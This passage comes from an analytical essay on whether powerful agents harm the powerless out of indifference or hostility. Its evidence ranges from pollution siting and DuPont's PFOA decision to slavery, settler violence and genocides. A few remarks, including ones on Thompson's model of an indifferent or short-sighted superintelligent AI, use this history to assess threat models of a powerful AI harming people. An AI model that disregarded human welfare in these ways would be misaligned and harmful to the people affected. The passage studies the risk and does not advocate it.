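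The circle method also has problems. Mohai and Saha compared people inside the circles with people in the rest of the country, including the countryside. If waste companies prefer industrial cities, and cities have more minority residents, a racial difference will appear even if no company considers race when it picks a site within a city. When they accounted for property values and class, they counted every tract mostly within 3 kilometres of a facility, so a facility in a dense city could count several times and one in the countryside not at all. The Los Angeles study compared neighbourhoods within one urban area, which makes it less open to this criticism, and it still found that race mattered.

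County-level data are too coarse to show which side of town got a power plant. Clay and colleagues say they probably underestimate population change around the plants because they miss moves within a county. Averages can also exaggerate the link between income and pollution, which looked almost three times as strong when Colmer and colleagues used each tract's median income instead of individual tax returns.

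Companies also have more choice about where to put some facilities than others. An early power station had to be near its customers and its coal, and a factory needs suitable workers, but a waste company may find dozens of sites that would be about equally profitable. In the formula, when profits differ little between sites, even a small difference in the expected penalty or the welfare weight can decide which one the company chooses. Weak resistance and prejudice should therefore show up most clearly in the siting of waste facilities, where researchers have found the most evidence of them.

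### How earlier discrimination makes a site cheap

The four explanations can work together, because prejudice in one decade can create the cheap land and weak resistance that an indifferent company looks for in the next. Mohai and Saha describe how this happened in American cities. In the early and middle twentieth century, officials used zoning to keep races apart and to put industry in minority districts. Property owners signed agreements that barred Black buyers. Banks refused to lend to minority families who wanted to buy in mostly white areas, a practice called redlining, and estate agents steered those families towards districts that were already mostly non-white. Companies that later looked for land where industry was permitted often found it next to the people these practices had kept there. Sociologists call this side-effect discrimination, because unfair treatment in one area of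 life leads to unequal results in another, even if nobody there intends them.

A hypothetical example shows why studies of siting can miss this. Two districts start out alike, but banks and officials keep Black families out of the western one and allow industry only in the eastern one. Decades later, land for a plant costs $4 million less in the east. Residents there also have less political influence, so the company expects to pay $3 million less in penalties. An indifferent company therefore gains $7 million by building in the east. A researcher who accounts for land costs and resistance will find that race had no effect on the decision, and will be right about the company's motive. But without the earlier discrimination, the company would have been just as likely to build in the west.

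A study that finds no effect of race after accounting for land prices is therefore stronger evidence that the company was not prejudiced than that the society around it was not. The residents' exposure is a by-product of the company's search for profit and also a result of other people's prejudice. How much harm we attribute to indifference depends on how we count such cases. The share will look larger if we count only the motive of whoever made the last decision than if we also count the motives of those who shaped the neighbourhood.

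Housing discrimination can also help explain who moves in later. If pollution makes housing cheap, poorer people of any race have a reason to move there, but discrimination makes it harder for Black families to leave once they can afford to. This fits the small effect of windfalls and the higher exposure of even the richest Black taxpayers. However, those taxpayers may also have wanted to live near relatives, jobs or churches, and researchers cannot use tax returns to separate these reasons from discrimination. Between 1984 and 2016, the air richer Black people breathed became cleaner relative to that of poorer Black people. Colmer and colleagues found that this happened almost entirely because Black people had moved, rather than because the air had improved in historically Black neighbourhoods. Those moves did not reduce pollution for the people who stayed.

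A site can stay industrial after its original plant is gone. Dollars & Sense's *The High Costs of the Cloud* (2026) describes how developers demolished the coal-fired power station at Homer City, in western Pennsylvania, and quickly announced plans for a 10-billion-dollar gas-powered plant and an AI data centre on the same site. Reusing such land may save a company money, whatever it thinks of the neighbours. When companies build data centres on old industrial sites, the people nearby will often be living there because of earlier siting decisions, migration and housing rules.

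Records of where companies built cannot show how much profit they turned down elsewhere. Stronger evidence about motive has to come from places where what it costs a company to harm people changes sharply over a short distance, such as at some borders, or from companies' own records of what they knew and what they refused to pay for.

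## Two closer tests of motive: borders and a company's files

A state border affects who can punish a polluter much more than who breathes the smoke. Two families a mile apart may live equally far downwind of the same power station, but if the border runs between them, only one can vote for the governor whose officials licensed it. The families are likely to be similar in most other ways.

Borders are therefore a better test than neighbourhoods of whether a manager chose a site out of prejudice or because the people nearby were less able to resist. Dislike of Black people might lead him to build near them anywhere in a state, but it would give him no reason to prefer the downwind edge. Wanting to avoid trouble would give him a reason, because people in the next state have no representatives in the legislature that oversees him and face extra legal obstacles if they object.

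### Building upwind of another state

Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017), in *How states make their own air pollution somebody else's problem*, tested whether polluters cluster at these edges by mapping 16,211 major air polluters in the United States and 20,536 sites that generate hazardous solid waste. Both kinds of site need roads, water and a population nearby, but the wind carries away only the air pollution. At the point in a state farthest from its downwind border, the odds that a site was an air polluter rather than a waste site were 22.4 per cent lower than at the border. The pattern was stronger for sites that release highly toxic substances into the air.

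Companies may choose these places to avoid opposition, or state governments may steer them there to get the jobs and taxes without the pollution. Monogan and colleagues could not tell which mattered more. According to the American Journal of Political Science's summary, *Gone with the Wind*, the pattern was weaker in states with strong environmental programmes and stronger in states that offered industry more incentives. State officials probably played some part, since we might expect the opposite if companies were mainly trying to escape strict regulators at home.

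A power station may stand at the edge of a state for an innocent reason, because rivers often serve as borders and also supply cooling water. In the working-paper version of *Downwind and Out* (2021), the economists Morehouse and Rubin found that about 46 per cent of the length of state borders and 27 per cent of county borders run along water. About 57 per cent of coal-fired generating units were within 5 kilometres of a county border, and 62 per cent were within 250 metres of water. But the need for water would not explain a preference for the downwind side of a county, since a river on the upwind side cools a plant just as well.

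Morehouse and Rubin built their test on this fact. For each plant, they took the average wind direction over about two decades and drew one triangle spreading downwind and another spreading upwind. They then measured how much of the plant's home county, and separately its home state, lay inside each triangle. If nobody had considered the wind when choosing the site, the downwind area should be the smaller one about half the time. They counted the plants for which it was smaller and calculated how often the same number of fair coin tosses would produce at least that many heads.

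They ran the same test on gas-fired plants, which also need land and power lines but pollute much less, so companies and officials have less reason to care where the smoke goes.

| Where less land lay downwind than upwind | 515 coal plants | 1,258 gas plants | Expected if wind played no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the home county | 58% | 49% | 50% |
| In the home state | 54% | 46% | 50% |
| In both | 35% | 25% | 25% |

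Coin tosses would produce the county result for coal about three times in 10,000, and the state result about three times in 100. *Downwind and Out*, the published version (Morehouse and Rubin, 2026), also concludes that decision-makers chose sites for coal plants, but not for gas plants, to reduce pollution at home.

The effect is real but modest. The county figure would result if about 15 per cent of coal plants had always gone where less of the county lay downwind and the rest had gone wherever was convenient. For the state figure, the share would be about 8 per cent.

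The gas plants are also a less reassuring comparison than they seem. At the state level, chance would produce a figure as low as their 46 per cent less than one time in a hundred, so something other than chance linked their sites to the wind. Morehouse and Rubin suggest that gas plants may have taken the downwind side of rivers or lakes shared with coal plants. Alternatively, companies may have switched their worst-placed coal units to gas. In that case, part of the pattern among the remaining coal plants comes from decisions about which plants to keep rather than where to build them.

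The share of coal plants with less of their county downwind than upwind was about 58 per cent both before and after Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1963. Companies that built before then could not have been trying to escape the later federal standards. They, or the officials who dealt with them, must have had local reasons, such as residents' complaints or concern for residents.

People downwind may also differ from people upwind in more than their votes. Du, Rentschler and Russ (2023), in *People's Unequal Exposure to Air Pollution*, traced the smoke from coal plants around the world and estimated that it reaches 2.3 billion people, including 247.5 million who breathe smoke from plants in other countries. Close to the plants, the areas downwind were poorer than the areas upwind. Companies might have chosen sites upwind of poor people, or richer people might have moved out of the smoke,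 so comparing people across a border does not isolate the effect of the vote.

Much of the pollution from coal plants would cross borders wherever companies built them. According to Morehouse and Rubin, half of the emissions leave the state within six hours, and 99 per cent leave the county. A county that approves a coal plant therefore mostly affects the air of people who live elsewhere.

### When the border moves

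Brazil is a better test because its county borders have moved while its rivers stayed in place. The number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000 as districts broke away to form their own. A stretch of river in the middle of a county could become the last stretch before the border. The same people lived downstream, but they could no longer vote in the upstream county's elections.

In *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (2017), Lipscomb and Mobarak used 5,989 water samples from 372 pairs of monitoring stations to compare each place before and after county borders moved. They looked at biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that bacteria use up breaking down sewage and other organic waste. It rose by 1.5 to 3 per cent for every kilometre closer a station was to the point where the river left the county, and by about 3 per cent for each extra border the river crossed.

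The most likely cause is housing without proper sewers. Brazilian counties control zoning and can decide whether to allow temporary housing close to a river. Nighttime satellite images show that lights along the rivers grew slightly faster in the parts of counties that had become the most downstream. Pollution from soil erosion, which officials cannot easily move from one end of a county to the other, showed no consistent pattern around borders.

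The main worry is that districts might break away in places where the water was already getting worse. Lipscomb and Mobarak checked this by pretending that each county had split earlier than it did. The estimated effect of an extra imaginary border was not statistically significant, but it was more than half as large as that of a real one and too imprecise to rule out the full effect. The rise in pollution towards the downstream border is more convincing evidence, since it did not appear before the counties split. The results also held when they allowed for rivers that form the border.

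Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, studied US states that had taken over enforcement of the Clean Water Act from the federal government. She found water quality was 4 per cent worse downstream of these states, at a cost of about 17 million dollars a year. That is a small loss for a whole country, perhaps because federal law still limited what the states could allow.

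An official who pushes pollution towards the border may still care about his own constituents. Lipscomb and Mobarak's model assumes a local politician who, when choosing a site, gives his constituents' welfare a positive weight and the welfare of people downstream a weight of zero. A politician who cared about nobody but wanted to win the next election would make the same choice. We cannot distinguish these two politicians using the border studies, but in both cases people across the border suffer because the politician gives their welfare no weight. Hostility is a much less likely explanation, since it would be odd for officials to dislike only the neighbours who live downwind or downstream.

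### What DuPont knew

Lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont brought out thousands of internal documents that show what people knew when they made a decision, which maps cannot do. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), the legal scholar Roy Shapira and the economist Luigi Zingales used these documents to reconstruct one decision from 1984.

The chemical was perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA, or C8). DuPont began using it in 1951 to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, near the Ohio border. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds (about 770 tonnes) of it through its chimneys, into the Ohio River and into landfills that leaked into drinking wells.

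DuPont learned in stages that PFOA was dangerous. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and in 1979 its laboratory reported that PFOA killed dogs. By then the company also knew that PFOA does not break down in nature and builds up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in unborn rats whose mothers had received PFOA. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with the chemical and found eye and nostril defects in two of the babies. It moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

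In 1984 DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains around the plant, and the samples contained PFOA. That May, the heads of nine business units met at company headquarters to consider whether to stop using the chemical, keep using it but reduce emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They decided to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled its production.

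### Why polluting paid

According to a memo from the meeting, an incinerator to cut the emissions would have cost 1 million dollars to build and 1 million a year to run, while replacing PFOA would put between 100 and 200 million dollars of yearly profit at risk. Shapira and Zingales converted these figures and the later outcomes to their 1984 value. This makes later sums smaller, because a company can invest its money until it has to pay.

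| Item | Value in 1984, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Profit from making Teflon with PFOA | about 1,100 |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people near the plant | at least 369 |
| Fines, damages and settlements up to 2017 | about 100 |
| Building and running the incinerator | 18.8 |

The harm estimate covers only six diseases and leaves out environmental damage. Even so, it is almost 20 times the cost of the incinerator. Society would have been far better off if DuPont had built the incinerator, and the company could have kept nearly all its profit.

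The company's own interest was different, because it would pay only if someone caught it, and only much later. It eventually paid about 1.1 billion dollars, including 670 million in 2017 to settle some 3,500 claims. Because most of the money fell due decades after the meeting, the total was worth only about 100 million in 1984. The incinerator would have cost roughly 19 million, so polluting was more profitable if executives thought the chance of getting caught was below 19 per cent. If every payment had come ten years earlier, the total would have been worth 255 million in 1984, and that threshold would have fallen to 7.4 per cent.

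The 19 per cent figure assumes that the incinerator would have saved DuPont all 100 million. But the company had been releasing PFOA for 33 years, and an incinerator could not have removed what was already in the ground. If it had prevented only half of the payments, polluting would have paid at any chance below about 38 per cent. On the other hand, the calculation ignores damage to DuPont's reputation and any payments after 2017, which would both lower the figure.

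No document records what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19 per cent, because DuPont's exposure depended on several unlikely events:

- The farmers who first sued, the Tennants, found through a family connection a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files.
- DuPont's managers and lawyers wrote frank emails without realising that the company's servers would keep them and that opponents could search them.
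- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people who had been near dangerous substances claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, instead of simply sharing it out, and scientists used the results to link PFOA to six diseases.

If the four events were independent and each had a one-half chance, all four would happen about 6 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any outcome seems unlikely once someone lists everything that led to it, and DuPont might have been found out in some other way.

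Better evidence comes from what other companies were hiding. In 1991 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks they had previously kept to themselves. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Executives in 1984 therefore had good reason to think that a company could keep such a secret.

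### Why nobody stopped it

Lawsuits, regulators and the fear of a bad reputation are supposed to back each other up. If officials are too friendly with a company, its victims can still sue, and if the courts are slow, customers can still go elsewhere. In this case all three failed for decades, mainly because each depended on information that DuPont controlled.

People could not sue over a chemical they had never heard of. The Tennants began to suspect the plant in the 1990s, when their cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, but even they did not know what was in the water. The company took care to leave little evidence. One of its lawyers ran workshops for employees on what not to write down, and in 1994 executives received numbered copies of a memo about PFOA and had to return them for shredding.

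Regulators also relied on DuPont for information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, treated chemicals already on the market as safe unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and that evidence usually had to come from the company selling the chemical. DuPont reported PFOA under several different names, which made it harder for officials to connect the reports. When it found PFOA around the plant at levels above its own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150 parts per billion.

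The company also had close ties to the officials who dealt with it. A state regulator who signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out. Some of DuPont's lawyers joined the state agency that monitored the agreement. For a chemist in that part of West Virginia, DuPont might be the only other employer, so making an enemy of the company was risky.

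Fear for their reputations failed to deter the directors partly because the publicity came so late. By the time national newspapers took up the story in 2003, 19 of the 29 people Shapira and Zingales identified as directors in 1984 had retired or died. Press coverage linked none of the 29 to the pollution. The local press had little reason to investigate its main advertiser. Many residents sided with the company that employed them, and some walked out of restaurants when the Tennants came in.

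### What the files show about motive

The harm was a by-product. DuPont could have made Teflon just as well with nobody living near the plant, and it gave up no profit to hurt anyone. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to harm people, let alone that they wanted to.

How little weight the executives gave the neighbours' welfare is harder to work out. The incinerator would have cost $18.8 million and might have prevented $369 million in harm. A company that gave its neighbours' welfare a weight above about 0.05 would have built it, even if certain it would never be caught. But this assumes the executives knew how great the harm would be. If they had thought it was only a tenth as large, they could have given the neighbours' welfare a weight of nearly 0.5 and still decided against the incinerator.

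The executives knew that PFOA was toxic and long-lasting, but they did not know what small amounts in drinking water would do over many years. The memo from the meeting recorded "a consensus" that long exposure at low levels was not a health hazard. It also left out important findings about the chemical, so some people at the meeting may have believed the consensus.

DuPont's response to its uncertainty is more revealing. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Not wanting to know about a harm usually suggests indifference, but a study would also have given evidence to anyone who sued. A company slightly concerned for its neighbours might refuse for that reason, so the refusal shows only that any concern was weak.

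DuPont was much more careful with its workers. It set strict limits on their exposure to PFOA, and the 1984 memo assured executives that actual exposure was below those limits. The memo contained no such assurance about the people drinking the water. Managers may have cared more about colleagues than about strangers, or they may have thought that sick workers would be easier to trace to the plant. The company's behaviour fits either explanation, as does a politician's treatment of people across the border.

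Some people inside DuPont did care. In 1984, its medical and legal staff wanted to stop using PFOA, and years later one of its lawyers complained in an email that the company would rather "save some money" than do what was right. Bilott questioned a chief executive under oath and afterward thought the executive had not known about the worst findings. The people who cared did not control the decision, and their concerns did not always reach the top of the company.

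### How far the case can be generalised

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender. It was rich enough to afford an incinerator, had a reputation to protect and was known for planning ahead. If such a company could profit from poisoning its neighbours, they argue, the usual theories of what deters companies must be incomplete. But DuPont's size also made it easier to hire former officials and keep the local press quiet. A small company might have less of a reputation to protect but also fewer ways to escape blame.

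We know what DuPont's executives wrote because the victims went to court. Nobody would have had a reason to demand the files of a company that had built the incinerator, or of one that polluted without anyone noticing. Court records leave out both kinds of company, so we cannot use them to judge how common DuPont's behaviour is. The large number of reports in 1991 suggests that concealment, at least, was widespread.

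The case is a better guide to when a company can profit from this kind of harm. PFOA was invisible, the diseases it caused took years to appear and also had other causes, and for decades hardly anyone outside the industry knew that the plant was releasing it. Many other industrial chemicals share these features. We can infer much less from the case about a smelter whose smoke kills nearby trees within a season, because the neighbours can see both the damage and the chimney it comes from.

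## When the powerful harm on purpose

DuPont wanted nothing from the people whose water it polluted, so it had no reason to hurt them on purpose. Slaveholders and conquerors did want something from their victims, so they are a harder test of the claim that most harm is a by-product.

### Counting the dead

On a first count, air pollution kills far more people than violence does. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight worldwide. Wars, massacres and fights between armed groups killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to *UCDP*, a press release from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. Applying the 2024 homicide rate of 5.1 per 100,000 people, from the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), to the world's population gives about 415,000 more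 deaths. The total is about 660,000 violent deaths, a twelfth of the number from air pollution.

But many of the pollution deaths have little to do with powerful agents. Smoke from people's own stoves and fires accounts for 2.8 million of them. Families burn wood, dung or coal indoors because they cannot afford anything cleaner, and no company profits from the smoke. Stoves also pollute the air outside. Homes produce 40.3 per cent of human-made fine particles and industry 25.2 per cent, according to *Toxicity-informed control of global PM2.5 emissions*. Other particles are natural, and Qatar and Saudi Arabia have the highest average levels in the world partly because of desert dust.

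Counting only deaths from outdoor fossil fuel pollution comes closer to measuring the harm that companies and governments do. The Lancet Countdown, a yearly assessment by health researchers, attributed 2.52 million deaths in 2022 to this pollution, according to Health Policy Watch's *Climate Change Is Here and It's Killing Millions*. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) put the figure for 2021 at 2.09 million. Most of the difference probably comes from changes in method, since the world did not burn a fifth more fuel in one year. Transport was the largest source, and drivers breathe the fumes too.

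Other industrial by-products would raise the total further. Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally* reports an estimate that lead caused 3.5 million deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2023. Much of that lead came from petrol, paint and batteries. The new estimate moved lead from 18th to 8th among the world's risk factors for death, so later research could easily move it again.

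The figures for violence need just as much care. Homicide counts include only unlawful killings by someone who meant to kill or seriously injure (Our World in Data, 2026), so they leave out any killing the law permits. Most murderers are not powerful agents. Organised crime accounted for only 22 per cent of homicides, according to Global Issues' *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (2023). Partners and relatives killed almost 60 per cent of female homicide victims in 2024, and some of those women were fully powerless, unable to leave or get help.

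The clearest examples of the powerful killing the powerless are deliberate killings of civilians by governments or armed groups, which researchers call one-sided violence. War deaths in general are a less clear example because many of the dead are soldiers, who can fight back. One-sided violence killed about 76,500 people in 2025, more than five times as many as the year before, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

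Researchers disagree even about the number of these deaths. In 2025, the UN's tally of civilians killed in armed conflict fell by 23 per cent, to 37,163, while the Uppsala count of one-sided killings rose sharply. In *Conflict trends*, Rustad (2026) used the Uppsala data to count more than 255,000 deaths from organised violence, about 10,000 more than Uppsala University's own total.

| Cause of death | Year | Deaths | Main problem with the figure |
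|---|---|---|---|
| All air pollution | 2023 | 7.9 million | Includes household smoke and desert dust |
| Outdoor pollution from fossil fuels | 2022 | 2.52 million | Includes exhaust from people's own cars |
| Homicide | 2024 | about 415,000 | Few of the killers are powerful agents |
| All organised violence | 2025 | about 244,600 | Includes soldiers, leaves out hunger and disease |
| One-sided violence only | 2025 | about 76,500 | Varies enormously from year to year |

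Wars also kill people by destroying farms, hospitals and water supplies. The Geneva Declaration Secretariat (2008) suggested, as a cautious average, that four people die this way for each one who dies in the fighting. At that ratio, war and homicide together kill about 1.6 million people a year. That is still fewer than fossil fuels kill, but the gap is no longer overwhelming. Excluding deaths from ordinary car exhaust could make the two totals about equal.

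These indirect deaths are also hard to classify. A besieging army starves a city to capture it, but an army that cuts a power line may not care about the hospital it supplied.

### Years, freedom and decisions

A count of deaths gives the death of a man of 80 with heart disease the same weight as the murder of a man of 20. The Health Effects Institute estimates that air pollution took 232 million healthy years of life in 2023, or about 29 for each death. If each death from fossil fuels took between 20 and 29 years, the total was between 50 and 73 million years. The 660,000 people who died directly from violence lost about 33 million years, if we assume 50 years each.

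Including enslavement would close much of that gap. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day. If we count a year of forced labour as a lost year, forced labour and direct violence together account for about 61 million lost years, in the middle of the range for fossil fuels. Many people would refuse to put slavery and heart disease on the same scale, and adding the deaths from lead would make the harm from by-products larger again. But counting only deaths understates deliberate harm, because slaveholders want their victims alive.

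Violence does far more harm per decision than indifference does. Deaths from fossil fuels result from the choices of millions of companies, officials and drivers, hardly any of whom cause even one death a year, while a few commanders can order or permit a massacre.

Indifferent leaders can also kill millions with one policy. In 1958 the Chinese government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly, and a famine followed. Officials kept taking grain from starving villages to feed the cities and pay for imports. Estimates of the dead range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. The leaders gained nothing from these deaths, although their officials beat peasants who hid food. People who worry about a single very powerful AI have more reason to care about disasters on this scale than about whether indifference or hostility does more harm in a typical year.

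The count also depends on the century. Before about 1800, there was little industry to pollute the air, but conquest and slavery were common. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas, and nearly 2 million of them died on the way.

The deadliest by-product of that period was disease. Koch and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 55 million people, some 90 per cent of the population of the Americas, had died by 1600, mostly in epidemics that began with the arrival of Europeans. The colonists did not understand infection and seldom spread it deliberately. But they also drove people from their farms and worked them to exhaustion, which made the epidemics deadlier. Nobody can reliably separate the deaths that were a by-product of the colonists' aims from those that were a means to them, or show which kind of harm has been greater over the whole of history.

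### When the powerful need people

A slaveholder who doesn't care about his workers' welfare will treat them according to what they cost to replace. Ships landed more than 2 million enslaved Africans in Britain's Caribbean colonies, yet fewer than 700,000 enslaved people were living there when Britain began to free them in 1834. Mainland North America received about 400,000, but by 1860 the United States had almost 4 million enslaved people.

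Tropical disease and the brutal work of growing sugar explain much of the difference. But many Caribbean planters also reckoned it was cheaper to buy a new worker from the next ship than to support a pregnant woman and raise her child. As it became clear that Parliament might end the slave trade, which it did in 1807, more planters tried to encourage births. The change in the price of replacing enslaved people gave planters a reason to do this even if they cared no more about them than before.

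This history also tests the model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, where people produce nothing worth stealing until the AI pays them in advance. Thompson took the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's research on bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

Producing less does not protect people from someone strong enough to seize them and their families. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State as his private property from 1885 to 1908. When villagers would not gather wild rubber, his agents took the women hostage until the men brought in their quota.

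Leopold also had little reason to be patient. Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) recounts that he expected plantations elsewhere to undercut wild rubber within a few years, so he wanted as much as he could get before then. Millions of people may have died, mostly from hunger and disease, although the estimates rest on very sparse records. His agents treated the Congolese much as Thompson's model predicts a short-sighted AI would, except that the victims could not stop producing.

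### When the powerful want people gone

Settlers who want land have less use for the people living on it. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that settlers got rid of native people mainly to gain access to territory, not because of race or religion.

His best evidence is the way Americans defined race. A child of an enslaved mother was a slave, and people with even distant African ancestry counted as Black, so the number of people owners could exploit kept growing. But officials treated Native Americans of mixed ancestry as less Indian, which reduced the number who could claim land. White lawmakers looked down on both groups but wrote opposite rules for them, and each rule suited what white people wanted from that group.

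Wolfe used "elimination" to mean much more than killing. Officials also divided up shared land so that settlers could buy it, and sent children to boarding schools to make them forget their languages.

The methods worked together in California after the discovery of gold. Benjamin Madley found in *An American Genocide* (2016) that the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. He documented between roughly 9,500 and 16,000 killings by soldiers, militias and other settlers, about a tenth of the decline.

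Disease, hunger and forced labour caused most of the other deaths. Some of these deaths were by-products, but miners and ranchers had taken over the rivers and woods that people ate from, and used force to keep those people out. Counting only violent deaths would therefore make conquest look much more accidental than it was.

The state paid for many of the militia campaigns, and Congress later reimbursed it. The settlers got land and gold in return, so the spending need not have come from hostility. Some of the men who took part clearly hated their victims, and many said so, but the land would have given them a reason to attack even without that hatred.

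### When people resist a project

A company that begins with by-product harm may turn to deliberate harm when people object. Suppose a mining company plans to dig next to a village without considering the villagers. The dust and dirty water are by-products. Then a villager organises a blockade and becomes an obstacle. In the formula, her campaign raises the company's expected penalty, and having her jailed or killed would lower it again, provided nobody traces the crime to the company. The company now has a reason to harm her, even though it hates the villagers no more than before.

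*Environmental Conflicts and Defenders* (Scheidel and colleagues, 2020) examines 2,743 conflicts over mines, dams, plantations and other projects around the world. Opponents faced criminal charges in 20 per cent of the conflicts and physical violence in 18 per cent, and at least one opponent was killed in 13 per cent. All three were more common when Indigenous people were involved. The cases come from a database of known conflicts, so these rates must be much lower among all projects.

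Killing is usually a late step. Prosecution can remove an opponent at little risk to the people who want that person gone. In Indonesia, Indigenous Dayak people who opposed a pulpwood producer on their land and the pollution of their water later faced criminal allegations that could bring years in prison, according to a Global Witness release carried by allAfrica (2026). The head of a local support group said that each time the community acted to defend its land, an attempt to prosecute its leader followed.

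Global Witness, a campaign group, documented at least 124 killings of people defending land or the environment in 2025, and 2,375 killings and disappearances since 2012. Land disputes led to more than half of the 2025 killings. Colombia had 39 and Brazil 26. Of the people killed, 44 were Indigenous. *Latin America accounted for 85% of environmental defender killings in 2025* (Grattan, 2026) describes one of them, Vicente Fernandes Vilhalva, a 36-year-old from a Guarani Kaiowá community in Brazil that had long been trying to recover its ancestral land. Attackers shot him during a raid in November.

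The total fell from 196 killings in 2023 to 142 in 2024 and 124 in 2025, but Global Witness warns that many killings go unreported. Counts also depend on whom each group includes. Another group, Front Line Defenders, recorded 84 killings over land and the environment in 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Environmental Defenders Remain Among World's Most Targeted Activists*.

Companies' role in the killings is often unclear. Global Witness linked mining and other extractive industries to 11 of the 2025 killings, logging to eight and agribusiness to six, together a fifth of the total. It linked more than a third of all the killings to organised crime or hired killers, and hired killers rarely leave a record of who paid them. Non-lethal attacks are more common. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Navigating a global crossroads* (2026) counted 790 attacks in 2025 on people who had raised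 concerns about business, three quarters of them against people defending land, climate or the environment.

The 124 killings are very few compared with the 2.5 million deaths from fossil fuels. But murdering one organiser can silence a whole district, and a mine or plantation that opponents would otherwise have stopped may then pollute for decades. Some of the by-product harm therefore depends on the violence. Killings may be rare in a place because people can protest safely or because they are too frightened to protest.

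### When killing costs the killers

The clearest evidence of hostility comes from genocides in which the killers gave up something they badly needed. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, the German official in charge of the occupied Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked his superiors in Berlin whether he should kill all the Jews there regardless of economic interests. The army needed some of them as skilled workers in its arms factories. They replied in December that he should disregard economic considerations on principle.

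The same conflict arose in Poland in September 1942, when the army's commander there, Curt von Gienanth, protested that removing Jewish workers would seriously damage war production. His superiors soon retired him, and the deportations continued. The government's welfare weight on Jews was therefore below zero, because a government that gave their lives no weight would have kept workers it needed to fight a war.

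Greed and fear may have motivated the Holocaust as well as hatred. Germans stole an enormous amount from the people they murdered, which paid for part of the killing, but they could have taken the property and kept the workers alive. Nazi leaders also described Jews as a threat, and if they believed it, they saw the killing as self-defense. Heinrich Himmler told party leaders in October 1943 that he had ordered the killing of children too, so that they would not grow up to take revenge. Yet Europe's Jews had no army and had attacked nobody, so the Nazis' belief in the threat was far more likely a result of their hatred than its cause.

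The motives in Rwanda were more mixed. In about 100 days in 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary villagers killed more than half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The organisers were fighting a mainly Tutsi rebel army, and many killers took their victims' cattle and land. But farmers interviewed by the French journalist Jean Hatzfeld had left their own fields for weeks to hunt people hiding in the marshes. Those people owned nothing and threatened nobody, so the farmers gained too little from killing them to explain the effort.

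Genocides are rare, so hostility accounts for few of the deaths in most years, but the Rwandan genocide alone made 1994 the deadliest year for organised violence in recent decades. A hostile agent is also much harder to restrain than an indifferent one. Lohse's question gave officials in Berlin an economic reason to spare people, and they rejected it. Thompson's models assume a welfare weight of zero, so they offer no reassurance about a hostile agent.

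### What people do to other animals

Animals cannot vote, sue or bargain, so they are closer to completely powerless than almost any group of humans. People harm them on an enormous scale, but rarely out of hatred.

*The Ravages of Guns, Nets and Bulldozers* (Maxwell et al., 2016) examined the threats to 8,688 species listed as threatened or near threatened. Overexploitation, which means taking wild plants or animals faster than they can recover, affected 72 per cent of the species. Farming affected 62 per cent, mostly by destroying habitat, and many species faced both threats.

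Overexploitation includes logging, which affected more than 4,000 of the species. Loggers want the trees, so the loss of a bird that nests in them is a by-product. The ranking of overexploitation therefore doesn't show that deliberate use harms more species than by-products do. Hunting affected 1,680 species and fishing 1,118, compared with about 5,400 for farming, so land animals are in more danger from people who want their habitat than from people who hunt them.

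*The Direct Drivers of Recent Global Anthropogenic Biodiversity Loss* (Jaureguiberry et al., 2022) combined earlier studies that compared several causes of biodiversity loss, and found a similar result. Changes in how people use land and sea were the largest cause, and direct exploitation was the second largest. In the oceans, where people mainly want the fish themselves, direct exploitation was among the leading causes.

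A count of species is a poor measure of how many animals suffer. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, most of them chickens, and the fishing industry probably catches more than a trillion wild fish. A chicken farmer breeds his birds, feeds them, keeps foxes out and kills them on schedule, so he does not overlook them as the dam builder overlooks the ants. Bar-On and colleagues (2018) estimated that livestock make up about 60 per cent of the weight of all mammals on Earth and wild mammals only 4 per cent. Cattle and pigs far outnumber their wild relatives because they are useful to people, but their usefulness has not given them good lives.

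Nobody knows how many wild animals die when a forest becomes a field, so we cannot say whether people harm more animals by using them or by neglecting them. But the ants are a poor guide to how people treat animals in general, because the animals people deal with most are ones they want to eat, not ones that are in the way of something else.

### Which versions of the claim survive

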